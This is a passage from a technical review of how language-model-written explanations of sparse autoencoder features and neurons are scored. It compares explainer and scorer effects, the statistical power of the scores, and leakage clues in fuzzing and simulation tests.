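The simplest explanation for the flat scores is that the explainer lacks the necessary information. It is given excerpts that activate the feature, but no information about how the feature changes the subject model's output. A feature's causes and effects are often related, but they can differ. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. To describe such a feature from its inputs, an explainer would have to predict when the subject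 model is about to mention reputation, which means reproducing much of the subject model's computation.

An example from EleutherAI shows that supplying the missing information can improve an explanation without a more capable explainer. One feature was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks, and Llama 3 70B found no interesting pattern in them. The researchers then showed it the words that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself", and Llama correctly revised its explanation to include female pronouns.

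Puri and colleagues also tested explanations that needed no language model to write them. They multiplied a feature's direction by the matrix that the subject model uses to turn its final activations into word probabilities, and used the ten words the feature promoted most strongly as the explanation. These word lists scored 0.29 on faithfulness, against 0.21 for explanations from the researchers' usual method, but they scored lower on clarity, at 0.38 against 0.57. The word lists therefore improved faithfulness more than any change of explainer above the 1B model did.

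One feature in their examples makes words about trouble more likely. The language model's explanation described the words "into" and "trouble" in situations that lead to problems, which fits the text that activates the feature well. The list of promoted words, which began with "troubles, difficulties, problems", scored higher on faithfulness. The longer explanation says more about the input, but the extra detail doesn't help predict the output.

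These results mean that a higher clarity or purity score is weak evidence that an explanation will help someone steer a model by changing its features. Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used intervention scoring, their own test of a feature's effects. They strengthened a feature while the subject model generated text, then measured how much more predictable the explanation became to a scorer that had read that text. Many features with poor fuzzing scores did well on this test, and the overall relationship between the two scores was slightly negative.

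Features with weak effects may also keep faithfulness low regardless of the explanation. Very strong interventions can turn the subject model's writing into nonsense, which the FADE test doesn't check for. Puri and colleagues also ran the test only on features whose clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. A better explainer gets more features past that threshold, so its average may include harder cases that a weaker explainer's average leaves out, which could hide a real improvement.

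The fairest test of explainer capability would give every explainer evidence about a feature's effects and compare the resulting explanations. In their intervention experiment, Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer the words whose probability rose most when they strengthened the feature. But they used only Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would have described the effects better.

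## How much of a measured gain comes from the scorer?

When the same model writes and scores the explanations, replacing it with a stronger one may raise the score by improving either the explanations or the scoring. To separate the two effects, researchers have to test a weaker and a stronger model in all four combinations of explainer and scorer. Paulo and colleagues did this with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and found that the scorer mattered about as much as the explainer.

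### Four combinations of an 8B and a 70B model

The table gives the median fuzzing score for each combination, with the range of the middle half of the features in brackets. The figures come from the first version of the paper.

| | 8B model scores | 70B model scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model explains | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) |
| 70B model explains | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |

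Detection follows the same pattern. The median is 0.67 with the 8B model in both roles, 0.70 with the 70B model only as scorer, 0.69 with the 70B model only as explainer, and 0.74 with the 70B model in both roles.

If a study used the same model to write and score the explanations, switching from the 8B to the 70B model would raise the fuzzing score by 0.09. Those two results alone would not show how much of the rise came from better explanations. With the scorer held fixed, the better explanations add 0.06 when the 70B model scores and only 0.02 when the 8B model does.

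The total can be split into three parts. If $S_{e,s}$ is the score with explainer $e$ and scorer $s$, then

$$S_{70,70}-S_{8,8}=(S_{70,8}-S_{8,8})+(S_{8,70}-S_{8,8})+I$$

$$I=S_{70,70}-S_{70,8}-S_{8,70}+S_{8,8}$$

The first difference is the gain from upgrading only the explainer, and the second is the gain from upgrading only the scorer. The interaction, $I$, is the extra gain from upgrading both, beyond the sum of those two gains. For fuzzing, the total gain is 0.09, with 0.02 from the explainer, 0.03 from the scorer and 0.04 from the interaction. For detection, the total is 0.07, with 0.02 from the explainer, 0.03 from the scorer and 0.02 from the interaction.

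The interaction can't be attributed to either model alone. Dividing it equally gives the explainer 0.04 and the scorer 0.05 of the fuzzing gain, and 0.03 and 0.04 of the detection gain. However, someone who wants to know how good the explanations are should probably use the comparison with the stronger scorer, because that scorer uses more of the information in them. By that comparison, the fuzzing gain from better explanations is 0.06, and a study that upgraded both models would overstate it by half.

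Rounding in the published medians could change either interaction by up to 0.02, which is enough to remove the detection interaction. Each median also has a sampling error of a little under 0.01, given about 500 features and this much spread between them.

There is some doubt about the 8B model's results as a scorer in a later version of the paper. That version gives medians of 0.70 for both fuzzing and detection, where the first version gives 0.69, and its quartiles are identical to those it gives for the 8B model as an explainer. Two different experiments are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The first version is more believable because its quartiles differ between the two experiments. The medians for fuzzing and detection differ by only 0.01 between versions, but the doubt is more serious for simulation, where the later version gives the 8B model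 0.26 in both roles and the first version has no figure to compare.

### What a weak scorer misses

A weak scorer lowers the scores of good explanations the most. When the 8B model replaces the 70B model as scorer, the lower quartile of scores for the 8B model's explanations falls by 0.01 and the upper quartile by 0.06. For the 70B model's explanations, the falls are 0.06 and 0.09. This is partly because a score that is already close to chance can't fall much further.

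Suppose a weak scorer applies the explanation properly to a share $c$ of the excerpts and guesses on the rest. If a good scorer would reach an accuracy of $A$, the weak scorer reaches

$$A'=cA+\frac{1-c}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A'-\tfrac12=c\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

Every explanation would then keep the same share of its lead over chance. If we treat the 70B model as the good scorer, the 8B model's explanations keep 0.17/0.20, or 85%, of their fuzzing lead when the 8B model scores them. The 70B model's explanations keep only 0.19/0.26, or 73%. The 8B scorer therefore seems to reduce the lead of the better explanations more, perhaps because it can't apply some of their finer distinctions. The weaker simulator in the invented "stop" example failed in the same way.

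Researchers can only partly correct for a weak scorer afterwards. In its GPT-2 experiments, EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations depended on the scorer's size, but that scores from scorers of different sizes were correlated. It suggested using a calibration curve to convert one scorer's results into another's. That could work well for ranking features, but the Llama figures suggest it would work less well for comparing explainers. A conversion that raises the 8B scorer's 0.69 for the 70B model's explanations to the 70B scorer's 0.76 would also raise its 0.67 for the 8B model's explanations to 0.73, whereas the 70B scorer gives them 0.70. The gap between the explainers would then be 0.03, half the 0.06 measured by the 70B scorer.

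Even a 70B scorer can fail at fuzzing. When EleutherAI's researchers looked at individual features, they found that the scorer did well on correctly marked excerpts but very badly on wrongly marked ones. They suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, which worried them because the wrong brackets were on randomly chosen tokens and should have been easy to reject. The later median of 0.76 on Gemma 2 9B is well above the 0.5 that a scorer gets by accepting every marking, which suggests that the problem had at least eased, though the prompt and the features had changed too.

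To see which judgements go wrong, Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o and five other models rate how strongly natural excerpts expressed the concepts in Neuronpedia's explanations of SAE features. For each category of GPT-4o's ratings, the table shows the percentage of excerpts that each model rated the same way.

| Evaluating model | Concept absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
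| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

Puri and colleagues concluded that models smaller than 8B are probably inadequate, and that the two leading models, the 70B model and GPT-4o mini, perform comparably. But GPT-4o mini is better at recognising that a concept is absent, and the 70B model at recognising that it is clearly present.

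Mistakes about absent concepts affect many excerpts because absent concepts are so common. GPT-4o rated the concept as absent from 243,233 excerpts and clearly present in 19,716. The 8B model disagreed on about 18% of the first group, nearly 44,000 excerpts, and agreed on roughly 16,900 of the second. The table doesn't show how many of the 44,000 it rated as partly present, a category that FADE discards. If it rated even half of them as clearly present, its false cases would outnumber the genuine ones. Purity would then depend heavily on the scorer's errors, and an explanation could get a low score because of excerpts that don't match it.

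Puri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the reference because of its benchmark results, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4o, not accuracy. They did not repeat their comparison of six explainers with each evaluating model. Their results therefore show that weaker models judge excerpts differently, but not how much the gaps between explainers would change with a different evaluator.

### Simulators that matter more than the explainer

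Simulation requires more from the scorer than a yes-or-no answer, and in this method the choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of explainer. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that larger simulators do better. The later version of Paulo and colleagues' paper compares newer models as scorers on the same explanations. The simulation score is 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping Llama as the scorer and making Claude the explainer instead raises the score only to 0.30.

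The better scorer therefore raises the score four times as much as the better explainer does. If the two effects add up, a team that switched from Llama to Claude in both roles would report a gain of about 0.05, and only a fifth of that gain would come from better explanations.

Using Claude as the scorer brings no such gain on the yes-or-no tests. The fuzzing score is 0.76 with either scorer, and the detection score is 0.72 with Claude and 0.74 with Llama. The prompt may be part of the reason. For detection, Paulo and colleagues asked the scorer to find the examples that have the feature, but then told it to answer 1 if the sentence was "correctly labeled". That instruction fits fuzzing but makes little sense in detection, where nothing is labeled. A scorer that took it literally could do worse than one that guessed what the researchers meant, even if both understood the explanation equally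 well. This is only a guess about Claude.

The simulation result also weakens the case that explanation quality had levelled off at 70B. In the main comparison, Llama 70B scored Claude's explanations. Claude scores higher than Llama when both use Llama's explanations, at least in simulation, so Llama may also have missed useful information in Claude's. Testing this would require Claude as both explainer and scorer, a combination the researchers don't report. If the effects of changing the explainer and the scorer simply add, that combination should score about 0.30 + 0.33 − 0.29 = 0.34 in simulation and about 0.73 in detection. Clearly higher scores would suggest that Llama's scoring had hidden part of Claude's advantage as an explainer.

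In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research lab, fine-tuned an 8B model to serve as the scorer. They trained this simulator further to predict a neuron's activations from a description, whereas a prompted simulator gets only instructions and perhaps a few examples. They compared automated descriptions of 100 neurons with descriptions by human experts, and scored both sets with two simulators.

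| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Expert descriptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Changing the simulator shifts the scores by 0.21 to 0.23, about four times the gap between the two sets of descriptions. Two studies with different simulators could therefore report averages of 0.6 and 0.4 for equally good explanations. The smaller model produces the higher scores, so size is a poor guide to how well a model will simulate if only one of the models being compared was trained for the task.

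The order of the two sets stays the same, and so does their relative gap, at 11% to 12%. A simple kind of error would have this effect. Suppose the prompted simulator's predictions are a scaled version of the fine-tuned simulator's predictions plus errors unrelated to either those predictions or the true activations. Then

$$r_{\text{prompted}}=\rho\, r_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two simulators' predictions. If $\rho$ is similar for both sets of descriptions, the weaker simulator shrinks both scores by the same proportion. The scores fit this well, since 0.38/0.61 and 0.34/0.55 are both about 0.62. In this case a correction for the simulator would have worked, unlike with the 8B Llama scorer in fuzzing. The difference may be that neither of Transluce's sets was much harder to apply than the other.

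The fine-tuned simulator's scores might still be too high. It could have learned in training which tokens tend to activate this model's neurons in general, which could raise its scores for any description. Scoring each neuron with a different neuron's description would test this. If those mismatched descriptions scored well above zero, part of the fine-tuned simulator's higher scores would come from its training and not from the descriptions.

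Simulation scores guided the production of Transluce's automated descriptions, but the experts had no such help. Some of the automated descriptions' lead might therefore reflect a good fit to how one simulator predicts activations. The prompted Llama result is evidence against this, because the lead kept its relative size when the simulator changed. But both simulators' scores measure only how well predicted activations correlate with true ones, so they would not reveal whether the automated descriptions do badly at something else.

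### Descriptions that win on one measure and lose on another

Puri and colleagues tested Transluce's descriptions with FADE, using GPT-4o mini as the evaluating model. They took descriptions for a random sample of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. This group was only marginally better on FADE's measures of clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity, which suggests that the simulation score is not a good guide to overall quality.

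A description with low purity can still correlate well with a neuron's overall activity if it predicts the largest activations well, even though it leaves out other things that activate the neuron. Puri and colleagues see the low purity as a sign of polysemantic neurons that were not detected using the simulation score. But the top 10% is a different group of neurons from the full sample, so the fall in purity could come from the neurons as well as from their descriptions. The fall doesn't mean that choosing the highest-scoring of several descriptions for the same neuron would lower purity.

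A comparison on the same neurons is more informative. Puri and colleagues found that their own descriptions scored slightly lower than Transluce's on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They attribute this to Transluce having fine-tuned its explainer on descriptions with high simulation scores, which they say measure roughly what clarity measures but not responsiveness or purity.

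So the better explainer depends on the measure, but this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the scorer. GPT-4o mini was the evaluating model for all of FADE's measures, so the ranking changed because the measure changed. This doesn't show that a new scorer would reverse a ranking on the same test. Each team's descriptions also did best on measures that the team had worked with. Puri and colleagues had used FADE's results to improve their prompts, and Transluce had used simulation scores to improve its explainer.

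### Exchanging the roles of two models

A recent experiment suggests how much a result can change when neither model is weak. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (SAEs), Delisle and Tan (2026) examined how a few extremely large activations in many language models make one direction account for most of the variation in the model's activity. SAEs then use many features to rebuild that direction, and each training run arrives at a different set. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output.

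To see whether this made the features easier to explain, they took the 100 features that mattered most to the subject model's predictions from each kind of SAE. One language model explained the features, and another used the explanations to tell activating excerpts from random inactive ones. Delisle and Tan ran the test twice, exchanging the roles of Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, two open models of similar size from different companies. These are the average AUC scores for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model:

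| Explainer and scorer | Standard SAE | Direction removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.181 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.074 |

The new method helps in both rows, but it seems to help more than twice as much in the first. Nearly all of this difference comes from the standard SAE, whose score changes by 0.118 when the explainer and scorer swap roles, while the other SAE's score changes by only 0.011. With Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the scorer, the standard SAE's features score 0.551, which is barely above chance and makes them look almost impossible to explain. With the roles swapped, they look moderately explainable.

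The exchange can't show which role is responsible. Without an interaction, the difference between the rows is

$$(E_{\text{Mistral}}-E_{\text{Qwen}})+(J_{\text{Qwen}}-J_{\text{Mistral}})$$

where $E$ is a model's contribution as an explainer and $J$ its contribution as a scorer. Mistral could be the better explainer of these features, Qwen could be the better scorer, or both. Mistral could even be the worse explainer if Qwen's advantage as a scorer were large enough. Testing each model in both roles at once would supply the two missing combinations.

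Some scorers answer yes more readily than others, which can lower their accuracy even when they rank the excerpts correctly. AUC depends only on the ranking, so this tendency can't explain a difference of 0.118 in AUC, which must come from different rankings of the excerpts.

The difference is also about twice the 0.06 that a 70B explainer added over an 8B one in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test. The tests and features differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, and Delisle and Tan used only one SAE of each kind for each subject model. Still, a single pair of models is weak evidence of how explainable a set of features is, though better evidence of whether an effect is positive or negative. On GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and all three Pythia models tested, removing the direction raised the scores for the most important features whichever model wrote the explanations.

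### Do scorers favour explanations from their own family?

A scorer might do better with explanations from a related model even if they are no more accurate, because the two models share habits of wording and interpretation. Puri and colleagues mention a bias that could have this effect. A language model may name the language when it describes a feature that responds to a French concept, but leave it out when the concept is in English. Suppose a feature fires on English words for payment, and the explanation is just "words for payment". A scorer with the same habit would assume this meant English words and predict correctly, while a scorer without it would wrongly predict that the feature also fires on French ones. The related scorer's higher score would then depend on information that isn't in the explanation and that a human reader might not guess.

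The four Llama combinations can't show whether a model does especially well at scoring its own explanations. Such an advantage would raise the scores of the two combinations in which one model fills both roles, relative to the two mixed ones. That would increase the interaction, which is the sum of the two matched scores minus the sum of the two mixed scores. The interaction would also increase if strong scorers made better use of strong explanations, so the fuzzing interaction of 0.04 could reflect either effect. Both models belong to the Llama family, so favouritism towards a family can't explain it, but favouritism towards a model's own wording could.

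Claude's and the human's explanations roughly tie with Llama 70B's on fuzzing and detection, where Llama is the scorer, but beat them on the embedding score, where it isn't. This pattern would appear if Llama scored its own explanations slightly too high, but also if the embedding model gave higher scores to the way Claude and the human phrase theirs.

The embedding model's size is a less likely cause. Paulo and colleagues got similar scores from models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters, though they thought the method had not been studied enough.

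Claude's scores for Llama's explanations don't settle whether Llama favours its own explanations. Claude's detection score for them is lower than Llama's, which fits favouritism, but its fuzzing score is the same and its simulation score is higher. Any favouritism on the yes-or-no tests is probably no more than a few hundredths, but the differences between the best explainers are that small too.

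This problem remains with a single scorer if that scorer is related to one of the explainers, as it was in the comparisons by van der Ben and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues. Delisle and Tan avoid it by having each model score only the other's explanations, but the explainer and scorer then change together.

A better design would use several strong models to score every explainer's explanations, including at least one from a family that none of the explainers belong to. If Llama's explanations scored well only when Llama was the scorer, same-family bias would be the likely cause. If better explanations gained more with every strong scorer, whatever its family, the interaction would more likely reflect ability.

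Cost is not much of an obstacle. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that detection or fuzzing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $2,540 per million features, and simulation $96,000. Those estimates are based on five excerpts per feature. At the same rates, testing 500 features on 200 excerpts each would cost about $50 by detection and $1,900 by simulation for each explainer.

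## Can the scores tell a better explainer from a slightly worse one?

In published comparisons, a 70B explainer scores 0.06 higher than an 8B one on fuzzing and within 0.01 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With about 500 features, a gap of 0.06 is far too large to be chance, but a gap of 0.01 could be. Testing more features would solve only part of the problem, because scores on some of the standard tests change little from one explanation to another. A simple rule that ignores the explanation can even pass one of these tests.

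### How small a gap can 500 features reveal?

When Paulo and colleagues used the 70B model as explainer, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores between 0.67 and 0.86. In a normal distribution the middle half spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is roughly 0.19/1.35, or 0.14. If two explainers each explain a separate sample of 500 features, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

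$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.14^2}{500}}\approx 0.009$$

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors, or about 0.018. The gap of 0.06 between the 8B and 70B models is nearly seven standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 0.01 is only about one standard error and could easily be. The published figures are medians, whose standard errors are about a quarter larger than those of averages, but this doesn't change either conclusion.

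The simulation scores for Claude and the human covered only 100 features. Chen's reported standard errors imply that scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If simulation scores for SAE features vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two explainers' mean scores is about 0.028. The human's lead of 0.06 over Claude is then about two standard errors, and Claude's lead of 0.01 over the 70B model is well under one, so it could easily be noise.

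A comparison becomes more precise if both explainers explain the same features and the researcher averages the difference for each feature. Some features are easy for every explainer and some are hard for every explainer, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $n$ the number of features and $\rho$ the correlation between the two explainers' scores, the standard error becomes

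$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the standard error for 500 features falls from 0.009 to 0.004, so a gap of 0.01 is 2.5 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 3,100 features per explainer without pairing and about 600 with it. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainers the same features, but separate medians don't show how strongly the scores were correlated, so a reader can't calculate the paired standard error.

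One comparison in Chen's results shows how much pairing can help, though it is between two simulators, not two explainers. GPT-4 averaged 0.160 on 400 neurons, with a standard error of 0.010. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text, averaged 0.197, with a standard error of 0.009. The difference is 0.037, with a standard error of 0.013 if the scores are treated as separate samples and 0.006 if they are paired by neuron. Without pairing, it would take nearly five times as many neurons to reach a standard error of 0.006.

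The choice of test excerpts adds some error too. If a scorer is right 76% of the time and its judgements are independent, a feature's score on 200 excerpts has a standard error of 0.03, which is small next to the standard deviation of 0.14 between features. With only 20 excerpts, the standard error would be nearly 0.10, and about a third of the variance between features' scores would come from the choice of excerpts.

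### Exchanging one explainer for a similar one

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score changes when a different model writes the explanation. They chose two explainers of similar ability, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, both below their companies' best models, and expected little difference between them. Gemini Flash scored all the explanations. The subject models were Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. For each of about 250 features per subject model, both explainers received the ten excerpts on which the feature was most active.

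They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a feature's score when the explainer changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the explainer changes. An ICC near 0 means a feature's score with one explainer barely predicts its score with the other. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or above good. They also had Gemini Flash reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning, and calculated the ICC for these rewordings.

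| Measure and subject model | Mean, Gemini Flash | Mean, GPT-4o mini | ICC, new explainer | ICC, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

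(The simulation scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones from other studies. The published prompt asks for one prediction per excerpt, although the researchers describe the measure as a prediction for every token.)

The detection and fuzzing averages differ by only 0.005 or 0.006, and GPT-4o mini is behind on Pythia but ahead on Apertus. A gap of that size therefore doesn't show which model explains better, even where the sample is large enough to make it statistically significant. The largest gap is 0.037, for simulation on Apertus. If we use the ICC as an estimate of $\rho$, this is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. Length may explain part of it, since GPT-4o mini tends to write longer explanations. When van der Ben and colleagues limited both models' explanations to ten words, simulation scores fell on Apertus but barely changed on Pythia.

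Based on the ICCs, pairing would cut the standard error by 50% to 60% for detection but only 7% to 16% for fuzzing, because the two explainers' fuzzing scores for the same feature are only weakly correlated.

A high ICC doesn't mean that a measure is good at finding the better explainer, though. A test that ignored the explanation and gave each feature a fixed score would have an ICC of 1, but it would never detect an improvement in the explanations. Detection has the highest ICCs for a change of explainer, and they are only slightly below its ICCs for a change of wording. Either the two models' explanations were about as interchangeable as paraphrases, or the test was too coarse to distinguish them, since it used only ten activating and ten random excerpts per feature and one changed answer moved a score by 0.05. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it had no explainer known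 to be better.

Fuzzing has the opposite problem, because rewording an explanation changed its score about as much as replacing it with another model's explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. But their average fuzzing scores of 0.52 to 0.56 are barely above chance, so there was little real variation to measure. The reliability estimates are also very uncertain, since the 95% intervals for both of fuzzing's explainer ICCs include zero. Paulo and colleagues' medians of 0.70 and 0.76 are much further from chance, and their test used ten times as many excerpts per feature, so their fuzzing results may well be more reliable than those on Pythia and Apertus.

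### The excerpts can matter more than the explainer

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the explainer's effect with those of other choices. For each feature, they made five random draws of ten excerpts from the hundred on which it was most active, and each draw led to a new explanation and new scores. They estimated what share of the variance came from each choice. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

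| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 5%, 5% | 11%, 9% | 11%, 6% |
| Draw of excerpts | 50%, 47% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 8% |
| Text collection | 38%, 39% | 60%, 46% | 48%, 29% |
| Wording | 4%, 5% | 8%, 13% | 29%, 57% |

The type of SAE accounts for the small remainder. The shares add up to about 100%, so they show how the variance divides among these choices and leave out differences between features. The draw matters about ten times as much as the explainer for simulation and about twice as much for detection, while the two are similar for fuzzing.

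A single draw can give a misleading simulation score, as one Pythia feature shows. In three of the five draws, the explanation is "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the simulation scores are 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The other two explanations are nearly the same, and one of them scores −0.18. The detection score is 0.65 in every draw. If two explainers had written the same explanation for different draws, their simulation scores could have made one look far better than the other.

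The draws also changed the average over all features, which is harder to explain. The average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. If the draws were random and separate for each feature, their differences should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 150 features. The five draws also rank in the same order on both subject models. Each draw probably had something in common across all the features, perhaps a random seed that selected excerpts of the same rank for every feature.

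If so, the instability matters less when both explainers are tested on the same excerpts, because the shift affects both equally. It is a serious problem for comparisons between studies, because two teams with equally good explainers could report very different averages if they tested on different excerpts.

### Passing the test without an explanation

Even when researchers test two explainers on the same excerpts, the way they build the test can reveal the answers. Chen looked for such clues in fuzzing results for 500 random GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia. A typical test there has twenty activating excerpts and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts the activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the most active token is in the middle of 91% of them. In a correctly marked excerpt, the middle token is therefore nearly always marked.

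Chen's rule is to answer yes whenever the middle token is marked and no otherwise. It uses neither the explanation nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.979. The language models that scored the same items, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, were given the explanations and averaged 0.838.

The 0.979 figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code, but had to infer which version of the code produced the stored results. If Chen inferred the wrong version, the marks in the inactive excerpts would be in different positions. With those marks placed at random, the rule averages 0.880, which is still above 0.838, but it wins on only 523 of 1,001 scoring runs, which is consistent with chance.

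The number of marks is also a clue, regardless of their positions. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969. Chen found a similar clue in the current version of EleutherAI's own code, which always marks the same position in an inactive excerpt. That code also reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts for each feature. An explainer that merely repeats details from its exemplars could benefit from this overlap.

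OpenAI's 2023 data list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before its random ones, so an excerpt's position is a clue to its activations. Chen predicted the same high activation for every token in the first five excerpts and zero everywhere else. On 400 neurons this scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The comparison favours Chen's rule, because GPT-4 didn't see the order and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. But the result shows how much the simulation score depends on recognising the right excerpts. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for all its tokens raises the score to 0.288, even though these predictions contain no information about which token activates the neuron. An explanation that gives only the general subject of the top excerpts could therefore score as well as one that identifies the right word.

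Clues like these could make a better explainer look less impressive than it is. Suppose a scorer follows a clue on a share $c$ of the items, with accuracy $K$, and applies the explanation to the rest, with accuracy $A$. Its score is then

$$S=cK+(1-c)A$$

and the gap between two explainers shrinks to $(1-c)(A_2-A_1)$. If the explanations alone would lead to scores of 0.70 and 0.76, and the scorer follows a clue with 98% accuracy on half of the items, the scores become 0.84 and 0.87. Both explainers look better, and the gap between them is halved.

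Chen did not test whether this happens, because the explainers stayed the same throughout the study. The evidence on whether scorers use the clues is mixed. Three scorers each judged eleven activating excerpts with an unmarked middle token. Each accepted nine or ten of them, while a scorer using the middle-token clue would have rejected them all. All three also rejected all five inactive excerpts with a marked middle token. However, the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks also worked well. They might have been using the count, or those features might just be easier.

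Paulo and colleagues' random explanations had a median fuzzing score of only 0.51. A scorer that relied heavily on the positions or number of marks would have scored well above chance with any explanation. Such reliance is therefore unlikely to have made their gap of 0.06 between the 8B and 70B explainers much too small.

Scorers trained on such data are a bigger concern. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's excerpts and explanations, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model, trained on the excerpts alone, scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The first model did use the explanations, since its score dropped by 69% when it received explanations of other features. But its score fell to 0.193 on excerpts cut at random positions, even with the right explanations. Transluce's fine-tuned simulator might have the same problem, although Chen didn't test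 it.

Chen also examined whether a scorer can pick the best of several explanations for the same feature. Jev scored 105 explanations of 49 features, most of which had two explanations each. When Chen divided each feature's test excerpts into halves, the highest-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features, compared with about 52% expected from random choice. With so few excerpts per feature, the scores give some information about which explanation is better, but not enough to choose reliably for an individual feature. Averaging over many features cancels much of this noise, so the average can still show which explainer is better.

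### High scores and frequent errors

A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, even without giveaway clues. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the explanation.

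On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation (precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fitted the explanation (recall). Their harmonic mean, F1, averaged 0.56. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

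F1 was 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations contained information about their neurons. But among these 300 explanations, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Simulation scores may still be informative over a wider range, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The test also counted any positive activation, however faint, as active, whereas the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. Still, when two explainers' explanations all score above 0.8, the difference between their simulation scores may not show which explainer makes fewer errors.

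Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and the explanation says "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake only matters if "2001" turns up in a random excerpt. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is

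$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test would catch the mistake about 0.5% of the time, so an explainer that correctly left out "2001" would almost never score higher for it. Paulo and colleagues describe this mix of excerpts as a cheap way to reduce noise that introduces bias. It makes the averages more precise but hides some of the errors that distinguish a careful explainer from a careless one.

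Huang and colleagues then tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as completing a sentence about a year or naming a country's capital. While the model processed one input, they replaced a group of neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the answer changed to match the second input. For example, if activations from an input about Canada replaced those from an input about another country, the model should name Ottawa.

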